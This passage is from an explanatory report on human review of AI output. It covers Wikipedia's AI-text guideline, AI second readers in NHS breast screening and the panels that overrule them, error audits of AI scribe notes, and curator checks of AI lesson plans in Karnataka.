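Supporters of the March guideline give two reasons. One is that AI-generated text fails verification too often to be worth checking. Wiki Education's staff concluded that it takes far longer to verify an AI-generated article than to research and write one themselves. The other is a preference for human writing for its own sake. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write the content, and hopes readers will come to see the advantage of that. David Lovett, another veteran editor, thinks the rule should be even stricter.

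The first reason depends on how good the models are. Wiki Education's audit covered text written by mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Invented references have become rarer because many chatbots now search for real sources. But in September 2026 Ross said that current models are often right about the facts but still fail badly at linking a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who teaches with Wikipedia, told the same panel that every flagged text he had examined failed verification in some way, though a careful reader might find some such fault in many unflagged student essays too. If models learn to cite accurately, this argument will lose most of its force, but Barkeep49's would be unaffected.

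There is also decent evidence that AI helps editors with other tasks. Wiki Education asked students in seven classes to complete an anonymous survey each time they used AI, and they called it helpful in 87% of 102 responses. They had used it to find gaps in articles, locate sources and correct grammar, and none reported using it to draft text. These are students' own accounts, and the course had told them not to draft with AI, so the last result in particular may be inaccurate. But mistakes do less damage in these uses than in drafting. A useless suggestion for a source wastes a few minutes, and the student still has to read the source before citing it.

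The people who run Wikipedia take a similar position. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) describes the Foundation's decision to use AI to support editors and readers instead of generating content. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, would not let AI edit articles directly but thinks it could alert editors to news they might otherwise miss, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. One member of AI Cleanup has built an AI tool that compares an article's claims with its references. It makes mistakes, but it can find obvious mismatches across far more pages than volunteers could read.

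The ban is hardest on editors who use AI to draft a passage and then check every claim, because the guideline prohibits their text even though it may be sound. Wiki Education is more lenient and lets flagged text return once its author has matched each claim to a source. But this relies on paid staff to send the requests and follow them up, and most of Wikipedia has only volunteers.

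## Disputed AI readings in NHS breast screening

Unlike most errors that Wikipedia's patrollers miss, a cancer missed at breast screening usually comes to light, because the woman develops symptoms or a later scan shows it. Researchers can then check who flagged the original scan and whether colleagues overruled the one reader who was right. Several recent studies found cases in which that reader was an AI.

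### Two readers and a panel

The National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two trained readers, mostly radiologists and specialist radiographers, each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, colleagues make the final decision, a step called arbitration. Each service sets its own arbitration rules. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that, of 46 English centres in a trial, 13 gave disputed cases to a third reader and 33 to a group. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, to reduce false alarms.

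Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening recalls. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall, so at 96% specificity, 4% of women without cancer get a false alarm. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a screening that led to no recall and the next screening, usually because of symptoms.

Services also differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues compared the two arrangements in data on 1.1 million women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made almost no difference. So second readers seem to have copied some recall decisions, which then skipped arbitration at centres that arbitrate only disagreements. Centres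 recalled 4.16% of women where the decision was visible and 3.96% where it was hidden, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. Other differences between centres probably explain some of the gap in recall rates, because first readers also recalled fewer women where their decisions were hidden.

In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) found that second readers in one Scottish service agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. The researchers saw no harm to patients but could not rule it out.

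A senior colleague's opinion can't influence an AI that reads only the images, so using one as the second reader would make the two readings more independent. But the arbitration panel would then have the new problem of deciding how much weight to give the AI's reading.

### The AI as second reader

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on old scans of 50,000 women from two London centres. It excluded women whose scans the AI could not process and a few with unclear records, leaving 45,602. The study compared two versions of screening for each woman. One used the decisions of the two people who had originally read her scan. The other kept the first reader and replaced the second with an AI system developed by Google, some of whose staff co-wrote the study.

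One centre's rules sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other's sent every recall. Together these rules produced 8,732 cases, which 22 accredited NHS readers judged again in pairs. As in Berger and colleagues' tiebreaker design, the AI and the first reader had judged each case separately. Unlike in that design, each pair saw both opinions before deciding, after first looking at the scans, including any from the previous screening.

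Warren and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months of the scan. That gave 723 women: 352 whose cancer the original screening had found, 136 with interval cancers and 235 whose cancer was found at the next screening. The original screening had missed more than half of these cancers, so a sensitivity of about 50% is normal under this definition. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible at the time.

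After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5% respectively. The AI version was "non-inferior", meaning the researchers could rule out a drop of more than five percentage points, the limit they had set in advance. The plausible range for the difference in sensitivity was from 0.7 points worse with the AI to 3.2 points better.

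These similar results hide large differences in what the panels did. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of women:

| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| With cancer, flagged by at least one reader | 403 | 473 |
| Dropped by panels | 56 | 117 |
| Recalled in the end | 347 | 356 |
| Without cancer, flagged by at least one reader | 3,900 | 5,300 |
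| Dropped by panels | 2,330 | 3,860 |
| Recalled in the end | 1,570 | 1,440 |

With the AI, 17% more women with cancer were flagged for possible recall, but after arbitration the gain was under 3%. The arbitration panels decided against recalling about twice as many women with cancer as they did with two human readers. They also removed about 1,500 more false alarms, which left slightly fewer than without the AI.

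The second centre gives the cleanest comparison, because its panels saw every recall. With two human readers, the panels dropped about 16% of the flagged cancers and 70% of the false alarms. With the AI, they dropped slightly more of the false alarms (75%) but considerably more of the cancers (26%), partly because many of the cancers the AI added were harder to see.

### Ninety-three overruled cancers

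The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 cancers dropped in the AI version. Of those 93, the original screening had found 13, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening.

The AI had flagged about 105 of the cancers that the original screening missed (interval and next-round cancers), so the panels overruled about 76% of those flags. They overruled its false alarms about as often (74%, or 2,307 of 3,124). But they rejected only about 4% of its correct flags for cancers that people had already found. The new panels seem to have had the same blind spot as the original readers, so adding a panel did little to remove it.

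The panels were right 96% of the time when they overruled the AI's recall, so it would be unfair to call all 93 decisions careless. Accepting every recall they overruled would have meant recalling about 25 women without cancer for each extra woman with it, compared with four or five in ordinary double reading.

The AI was also sometimes right by luck. It marks suspicious areas with boxes, and experts had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these women, no box marked the cancer. A panel that rejected a box around healthy tissue was right about the box, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. In the other 48 women, the AI marked only the cancer in 24, the cancer and other areas in 20, and one of several cancers in four. The number of cancers a better panel could have caught is therefore probably closer to 48 than to 93. It could be lower still, because further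 tests might not have confirmed such an early cancer.

The panels may have behaved differently from real ones because their decisions had no effect on patients, the readers worked outside their normal hours, and only one of the 22 had used AI before. The study also had no comparison group of single arbitrators, so it can't show how much the second person in each pair contributed.

### Fewer readings and more disputes

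The AI appeals to the NHS mainly because it saves time, as the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) applied the same AI to scans from 115,973 women at five services. They calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would have reduced initial human readings by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, but increased arbitrations by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408.

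Kelly and colleagues assumed that one arbitration takes as much staff time as five ordinary readings. On that assumption, the total workload would fall by 32%. An arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a reading before the saving disappeared, so the conclusion that the workload would fall doesn't depend much on their assumption.

The extra disputes could still cause a bottleneck. Some services let radiographers do initial readings but not arbitration, so the people who spend less time reading may not be the ones who spend more time arbitrating. The increase in arbitrations depends on local rules. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that sent only disagreements to a panel and by 22% at the centre that already sent every recall.

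An AI with a badly set threshold would make this much worse. Kelly and colleagues also ran the system in the background at two services in the winter of 2023–24, without affecting patients. At first it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had chosen its threshold using scans from about 2016, and the scanning machines, the readers' habits and the mix of patients had changed since then. Resetting the threshold lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Had the AI been in real use during the first weeks, panels would have faced many false alarms and could have come to distrust it.

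### An extra look in Aberdeen

The GEMINI study used an AI on real patients and kept both human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for 10,889 women screened in Aberdeen in 2023. Two people read each scan, and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the scan, two or three senior readers looked at it again with the AI's marks.

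This happened in 1,345 cases. The senior readers recalled 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers in the same group, so the extra look raised the total by 10.4%. One in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same as for the centre's routine recalls.

Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to ordinary arbitration, where a colleague had decided against recall. The AI's marks probably helped the senior readers reverse those decisions, but the instruction to recall women even for subtle changes may have helped too.

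Of the 1,345 extra reviews, 63% took no more than 30 seconds, and the readers recalled fewer than 1% of the women in this group. They recalled almost a third of the 16 women whose scans took more than two minutes. Readers presumably spent longer on doubtful scans, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have uncovered more cancers.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women whom the senior readers did not recall had cancer, because the three-year follow-up isn't available. The London results suggest that some did. But overruling the AI carries less risk in this arrangement, because a woman whose flag the panel dismisses has still had two human readings and gets the same decision she would have had without the AI.

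Extra reviews added about 6% to the workload in this study. To offset this, the researchers simulated having the AI also replace the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed not to recall. The number of human readings fell by 31% if one person handled each extra review, by 25% with two people and by 19% with three. The study didn't test whether a larger panel catches more cancers than a single senior reader.

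### Better results in Sweden

The best evidence that AI improves screening comes from a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary double reading with a system in which an AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

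Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that AI-supported screening found more cancers without increasing interval cancers. The Swedish trial's sensitivity figures are much higher than London's mainly because the trial did not count cancers found at the next screening as missed.

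This trial tested radiologists who had an AI's help while reading scans, so it doesn't show that panels judge an AI's flags well, or that the NHS would get the same benefit by replacing its second reader with an AI. In the London study, the panel received the AI's opinion as one side of a disagreement, at least at the centre that arbitrated only disputed cases.

### Why panels discard correct findings

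Another Swedish study suggests that panels may hold an AI to a higher standard than a colleague. *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes the trial, in which two radiologists and an AI read the scans of nearly 55,000 women. A panel discussed every case that any of them had flagged. It recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by only the AI.

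For every 1,000 discussions, the AI's flags led to 46 recalls and about ten detected cancers, while a single radiologist's led to 142 recalls and about five detected cancers. On these figures, a flag from the AI alone deserved at least as much attention as one from a colleague. Distrust is one possible reason for the low recall rate, but the researchers acknowledged another, that the AI may pick up signs that are less obvious to a person. The 22% cancer rate among women recalled after an AI flag may also come largely from a few clear cases, so recalling more women because of AI flags would probably have found cancer in a smaller share of them.

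Earlier scans provide a more specific reason. When the senior readers in Aberdeen rejected a flag, 53.6% of the time it was because nothing had changed noticeably since the previous mammogram. In London, 75.3% of the 93 women with cancer whose AI reading the panels overruled had an earlier scan, compared with 50.5% of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI version. Neither AI used earlier scans, so the panels had information that the AIs lacked. Comparing scans is usually sensible, because a harmless mark tends to stay the same and a cancer tends to grow. But a slow-growing cancer can look much the same after three years, which may be why the panels dismissed some of the 93.

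Misplaced boxes probably also made the correct ones less convincing. The overruled cancer cases averaged 1.27 misplaced boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. A panel that sees one box around a harmless speck of calcium may take the next box less seriously. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey after the London study, 12 said the AI flagged calcium deposits too readily, and 15 rated it "somewhat trusted", the second-lowest of five ratings.

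### What might help

An AI that compared a scan with earlier ones could avoid many of the false alarms that panels now dismiss for lack of change, so its remaining flags would be more likely to be right. But it might also learn to ignore cancers that have barely changed, which panels tend to miss too. Some of the cancers it now flags would then never reach a panel.

Explanations are a less certain remedy. The London system drew boxes but did not show how suspicious each one was. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence score and the type of abnormality. A score could help panels decide which flags deserve a longer look if it is accurate, but Kelly and colleagues found that the system's scores did not correspond exactly to the probability of cancer. Naming the abnormality would give readers something to check against the image, much as the law students could check the AI's claims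 against the case file. Neither study tested whether these changes would improve panels' decisions.

Simply persuading readers to trust the AI more could do harm. The 2023 Scottish study cites an experiment in which incorrect AI suggestions swayed breast radiologists at all levels of experience, especially the least experienced. Panels need to get better at telling correct flags from incorrect ones, which requires knowing how earlier decisions turned out.

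The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* describes an audit already available to screening services. It collects cancers that only one of the two readers spotted and reports the results to each reader. It can also show whether arbitration is sending too many women with cancer back to routine screening. The same audit could include cancers that only the AI spotted.

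Readers would learn the wrong lesson from their own cases alone, though. On average, each of the 22 London readers took part in about eight of the 93 mistaken decisions to overrule the AI and about 210 of the correct ones. From that record, a reader could reasonably conclude that the AI is nearly always wrong when a panel disagrees with it. Pooling cases from many services would work better, especially if readers had to judge a mixture of overruled cancers and harmless flags before learning the answers. They could then practise telling the two apart without waiting three years for a handful of their own mistakes to surface.

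The much larger EDITH trial could supply such cases. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) reports that the trial has begun in Cambridgeshire and will expand to 30 sites, with at least one radiologist still reading every scan. If the researchers record every AI flag that colleagues reject and follow up those women, they can measure how often panels dismiss real cancers in everyday work.

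## Visit notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that drafts the written record of a consultation from its audio. A speech-recognition program transcribes the conversation, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note covering the patient's history, the examination, the diagnosis and the plan. The clinician then edits the draft and signs it. Usually no one else checks the note, whereas two people read every scan in NHS breast screening.

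AI scribes can make errors both in transcribing a visit and in writing the note. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes on simulated visits. Four produced transcripts, which averaged 13.9 errors per case, but only about a fifth of those errors reached the notes. Most of the errors in the notes were omissions.

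### Why omissions are hard to spot

An omission in an AI-written note is harder for a doctor to catch than a false statement. The doctor can see and question a wrong diagnosis of diabetes, but if the note leaves out that the patient was short of breath, the doctor has to remember it, and the rest of the note still reads well. Sorin and Klang (2026) add in *AI Scribe Safety* that the omission can spread, because later notes and referrals draw on the signed note. A colleague who reads only the note is even less likely to notice the omission, because they never heard the conversation.

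The one experiment that bears on whether omissions are harder to catch than factual errors doesn't clearly show that they are. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors properly, Epocrates reports. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But the experiment included only four errors, and checking a reply to a message is a different task from checking a record of a visit, so omissions may still be harder to catch in visit notes.

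### Physicians grading their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered to use a scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. They graded 356 drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day, so this was not peer review. They also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

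Omissions were found in 18% of the drafts, invented statements in 11.5%, and misplaced or misattributed remarks in 9.3%. The main result was that 94.7% of the drafts had no significant errors, meaning those with a severity of 4 or 5, but only 68% raised no concerns at all. If the 5.3% with significant errors is typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error.

These are only the errors the physicians noticed. Nobody compared the drafts with recordings, so the pilot can't show what they missed. They also graded far fewer than the 20 drafts each that the organisers had requested.

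The scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A physician may leave a note untouched after reading it carefully and finding it sound, or because they have stopped checking. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) treats the untouched notes as a sign that people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, but 14.9% is not suspiciously high given that 68% of the graded drafts raised no concerns.

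Heavy editing doesn't prove that clinicians checked a draft carefully either. The ear, nose and throat specialists found nothing wrong with any of the 26 drafts they graded, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 of their notes with editing figures. They were probably adjusting the style or adding material. Correcting a wrong dose in a 500-word note, by contrast, may change only one word, or 0.2% of the text.

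The pilot doesn't report whether the errors physicians flagged remained in the notes they signed, which would be more informative. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring editing over time. A sudden rise in unedited notes would be worth investigating, although better drafts could also cause one.

### AI drafts and human notes

The US Veterans Health Administration compared notes drafted by AI scribes with notes written by clinicians. Researchers gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, such as accuracy and organisation, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

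Notes written by people scored higher than the AI scribes' notes in all five cases. HealthDay (2026) reports that the gap was largest in the back pain case, where people averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI scribes averaged 20.3. Across the cases, the AI notes trailed most on thoroughness. According to Federal Practitioner, background noise and medical masks widened the gap.

The clinicians in this study knew that somebody would assess their notes, and had no patients waiting. Notes from a busy clinic may be much worse. At a South African hospital, unedited AI notes scored higher than handwritten ones in 48 of 49 encounters, according to *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*. Neither comparison shows how good AI notes are after a clinician edits them.

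### An audit of three scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes from three unnamed commercial scribes for specific errors. The notes came from 142 consultations: 57 British ones between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American ones and 40 written by the researchers. An AI model searched each note for errors, and two models then tried to refute the 5,898 findings that seemed important, with a third model settling disagreements. That left 618 findings, some of them duplicates, in 31.3% of the notes.

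Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for visits that took place by telephone. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, the note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needed. The test was somewhat unfair to the scribes because they had no patient records to consult. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, lowers the rate to 24.8%.

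These notes were all unsigned drafts, so the audit can't show how many errors a signing clinician would have caught. It also relied mainly on AI to check the AI-written notes, and the researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools. Two clinicians separately checked samples and upheld 32 of 33 findings. But they also accepted all 13 rejected findings that the researchers had mixed in, so either the AI reviewers were too strict in rejecting findings, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

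### Why the error rates differ

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the instructions to the reviewer. They had one of the AI models review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors, and told it to keep any finding that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model accepted 79.0% of the findings, up from 9.3% when it was told to refute them if it could. The share of notes judged to have an error was 27.8% under the full strict procedure and 96.5% under the milder instruction.

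| Study | Who judged the drafts | Basis for judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Physician who saw the patient | Knowledge of the visit | 32% of notes raised a concern; 5.3% had a serious error |
| Fox and colleagues, all notes | AI models, strict instruction | Transcript | 31.3% of notes had an error |
| Fox and colleagues, 115 notes | AI model, milder instruction | Transcript | 96.5% of notes had an error |
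| Anderson and colleagues | Graders | List of expected content | 26.3% of note elements had an error |

The first two studies both found a problem in about a third of notes, but this is probably a coincidence, because they used different methods on different material. The last figure is based on parts of a note, so it can't be compared with the others.

Strictness also affects which errors a study finds. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors in Fox and colleagues' audit, compared with 54–86% in earlier audits. Their AI reviewers accepted 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a suspected fabrication against what was said, but has to judge whether an omitted detail belonged in the note. The results are much closer when studies count the share of notes containing an omission, which was 15.4% in this audit and 18% in the Davis pilot.

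### How well colleagues agree

In clinical peer review, which long predates AI scribes, clinicians read a sample of colleagues' records and judge the quality of the care or the documentation, often on a scale. For example, *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* describes a plan for 80 reviewers to grade 4,000 hospital records on a five-point scale, with a fifth of the records each going to two reviewers to measure how well they agree.

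Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two reviewers each call 80% of records acceptable. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 78%, kappa is 0.10 / 0.32, or about 0.31.

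That is also the average from an early meta-analysis of peer review, although the meta-analysis used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near-agreement. A later review found values from 0.32 to 0.70, according to *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*. Researchers often regard 0.7 as good, but peer reviewers often fall short of it, according to *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training*.

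Reviewers agree far more when they only have to find facts than when they also have to make judgments. In *Medical Marijuana Documentation Practices in Patient Electronic Health Records*, reviewers who extracted 61 defined items from patients' records agreed 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.97. Checking a note against a recording requires both fact-finding and judgment. Reviewers should easily agree that a patient mentioned breathlessness, but less easily that leaving it out was an error. In a 2026 study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a measure similar to kappa. Peer auditors therefore need written criteria, and probably a second opinion on doubtful cases.

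### What a peer audit could add

An organised audit can reveal patterns that one clinician would take for isolated slips. If a scribe makes a particular error in one of every 200 notes, the typical physician in the Davis pilot, with 169 notes, would encounter it about once, while the whole group would encounter it about 38 times.

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organisation, pooled its clinicians' experience during a ten-week pilot covering 63,000 visits. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes how the organisation collected 1,252 detailed ratings and two staff members read more than 3,600 comments. The team gave each medical specialty its own findings and reported problems to the vendor, which made improvements. But the ratings and comments came from the clinicians using the scribe, so errors that none of them noticed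 could not appear in the feedback.

A recording helps with those errors, because a colleague can listen for what the note leaves out. Kaiser Permanente does not keep the audio, but its scribe also produces a transcript. An auditor who has only the transcript will find facts that the language model dropped but may miss words that the speech recognition got wrong. For example, if the software transcribes one drug name as another, the wrong name will appear in both the transcript and the note.

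Even the audio is incomplete, since a doctor may notice something during an examination without saying it aloud. The clinician who signs the note knows what they noticed but may forget part of the conversation, which the auditor can replay. The clinician and the auditor should therefore tend to miss different errors.

No published study appears to have compared a signing clinician's review directly with a peer audit of the same AI-written notes. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that there was no research even on the edited notes that enter patients' records. The closest evidence comes from older dictation software. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues checked 217 notes against the original audio after the software produced them, after professional transcriptionists edited them, and after the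 physicians who had dictated them reviewed and signed them.

| Stage | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the physician signed | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists cut the number of significant errors by about 91%, and the physicians then removed roughly half of the rest. This doesn't prove that transcriptionists are better checkers, because the physicians received only the errors the transcriptionists had missed, but it does suggest that a second person can remove many errors before a note is signed. However, the transcriptionists edited every note, while an audit usually covers only a sample. A recent review, *For the record*, cites a fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in a passage on clinicians' editing, but if those figures come from this study, the transcriptionists made most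 of the reduction.

A small sample catches few errors directly. The reviewers in the marijuana study took an average of 17.7 minutes per record. At that speed, checking 1% of the notes in the Davis pilot would take about 22 hours and find around four of the roughly 400 serious errors, if the reviewers missed none. The audit would be worthwhile mainly if the vendor used its findings to fix the scribe or other clinicians learned from them what to look for. NHS England already requires organisations that use AI scribes to audit their notes regularly, according to Fox and colleagues, but there is no agreed standard for counting errors.

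AI could help auditors choose which notes to read. Fox and colleagues found that AI models were poor at spotting omissions when asked to judge a whole note. They did better when they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Among the commercial scribes' notes, this method flagged 52% of those with a verified omission and 22% of those with no known error. If about 15% of notes contain an omission, roughly 30% of the flagged notes would have one, about twice the rate in a random sample. Auditors would still need to read some random notes to learn what the AI misses.

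Human auditors could work in the same order, listing the important facts from the recording before opening the note. This would be a form of independent review, since a fluent draft could not influence their view of what mattered in the visit.

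## Lesson plans and tutoring advice checked by teachers

A lesson plan describes something that hasn't happened yet, so teachers can't check it against a record the way an auditor can compare a visit note with a recording of the visit. They can judge it only by reading it, or by teaching from it and seeing how the class responds. That response is much harder to interpret than a failed software test. A lesson may go badly because of the plan, the class, the teacher or the time of day, and it may go well despite a weak plan because good teachers fix problems as they go. Some faults are easy to spot, such as a wrong answer marked as correct in a quiz, but a plan that leaves out half the topic may cause no trouble until the exam.

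Even in a large experiment, it is hard to measure how teachers' planning affects pupils' results. In the study plan for *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a trial in England, Roy, Aston and colleagues considered measuring pupils' science scores. They would have needed 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. But only about a third of the test would have covered topics taught during the trial, so an effect of that size on those topics would have been only about 0.07 on the whole test. Detecting an effect about a third as large takes roughly nine times as many schools, so they would have needed well over 1,000. They decided instead to measure teachers' preparation time and have a panel judge the materials.

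### How teachers pass material on

Teachers often plan lessons with colleagues at their school, and many science departments keep a shared stock of slides and worksheets. Roy and colleagues assigned whole schools to use ChatGPT or avoid it, partly because teachers in the same school might otherwise have passed material between the two groups. Teachers also swap material in online groups and on websites where anyone can upload a lesson.

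The best known of these websites in the United States is Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace where teachers sell materials to each other. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which more than half of history teachers had used it. Teachers often adapt what they download, which could serve as a check. But another study cited in the paper found that they mostly tailored the material to pupils' abilities and interests, and seldom improved the quality of the content.

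A lesson's popularity with other teachers may not be a reliable sign of its quality. For *The Supplemental Curriculum Bazaar*, a review published by the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank, Polikoff and Dean (2019) had subject experts rate 328 of the most popular high school English downloads from Teachers Pay Teachers, Share My Lesson and ReadWriteThink. The experts considered most of them not worth using, according to THE Journal's *Research Finds Supplemental Content for High School ELA Not Worth Using* (2020). Most scored 0 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. The texts in the lessons were generally good, as Education Next's *The Supplemental Curriculum Bazaar* reports, so the weakness was mainly in how the lessons used them.

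This shows that popular materials can be poor, but not whether they are better or worse than unpopular ones, because the experts rated only popular ones. The education commentator Stephen Downes also objects that the experts' standards may be the problem. Teachers might reasonably value a worksheet that keeps a difficult class busy, even if an expert would give it a 0. Still, downloads are weak evidence of quality by any standard, because teachers download a resource before they have taught with it, and the count includes those who then discard it.

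### Lesson plans in Karnataka

Shiksha Copilot, a lesson-planning tool for government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka, has people check the material before teachers get it. *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's use by 1,043 teachers in 757 schools between December 2024 and March 2025. Some of the researchers work at Microsoft Research, and the team helped design the tool it evaluated.

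A language model drafted the learning objectives for a topic from the state's textbooks, and one of 15 English-medium curators, all experienced teachers or student educators, corrected them. The model then wrote a lesson plan in separate blocks, such as an activity or a set of questions, and a curator rated and edited each block. Another model translated the finished plan into Kannada, the state's main language, and one of eight Kannada-medium curators corrected the translation. Teachers then made their own copies, which they could edit.

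| What people checked | Who checked it | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning objectives | English-medium curator | Extensive edits |
| English plan | English-medium curator | 4.1% of 7,744 blocks |
| Kannada translation | Kannada-medium curator | 94.4% of blocks in 26 plans |
| Teacher's copy | The teacher using it | 85 of 5,542 plans (1.5%) |

Checking the objectives may have been the most useful step. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the model listed basic definitions but left out image formation and types of mirror. A curator who added these topics at the start fixed a gap that would have been harder to notice in a complete, fluent plan. Curators reported that good objectives usually led to plans that needed few changes.

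Most edits to English plans were cosmetic. Only 29% of the 314 edited blocks (about 92) had changes to content, or roughly one for every ten plans. Many of these changes corrected multiple-choice questions with wrong or repeated answers. Nearly all the Kannada edits were to language. For example, the translation model had used the word for spectacles where a science lesson needed mirrors. Such a mistake is obvious to a fluent reader who knows the subject, so the much higher edit rate in Kannada doesn't mean those curators were more careful.

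The Kannada-medium curators also provided an unplanned second check, since they read plans that an English-medium curator had already approved. They seem to have found few remaining problems with the content. This is mildly reassuring, but they read only 26 such plans, and their task was to correct the language.

### One curator per plan

The amount of editing depended heavily on who checked the plan. Some curators edited none of their blocks, and one edited 16.7%. Differences between curators accounted for almost four times as much variation as differences between subjects. Curators worked on different plans, so some may have received better drafts, and some of the English edits were matters of taste. But there was usually no second curator to catch an error that a lenient one missed.

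The study therefore can't show what share of the errors curators caught. Having two curators separately check the same sample of plans would have allowed a rough estimate. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. The second curator found 12 of the first one's 30, a catch rate of 40%. If that rate holds for all errors, the second curator's 20 are 40% of a total of 50. Together they found 38, so about 12 remain. This method, which ecologists also use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, assumes that the two curators miss errors independently. If they share a blind spot, more than 12 errors remain.

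Dennison and colleagues also did not measure whether pupils learned more. Teachers reported saving about two hours a week on planning, but the study had no comparison group, and only 406 of the 1,043 teachers completed both surveys.

### What teachers did with the plans

Teachers changed only 1.5% of their copies, but in interviews many said they adapted plans in their heads, using ideas from colleagues, training sessions and WhatsApp groups. One teacher with 18 years' experience said, "Actually, we teach much more than what's written down." Teachers could also catch problems that no curator could have known about. One found that the "beginner" mathematics material assumed number skills that the class was still learning.

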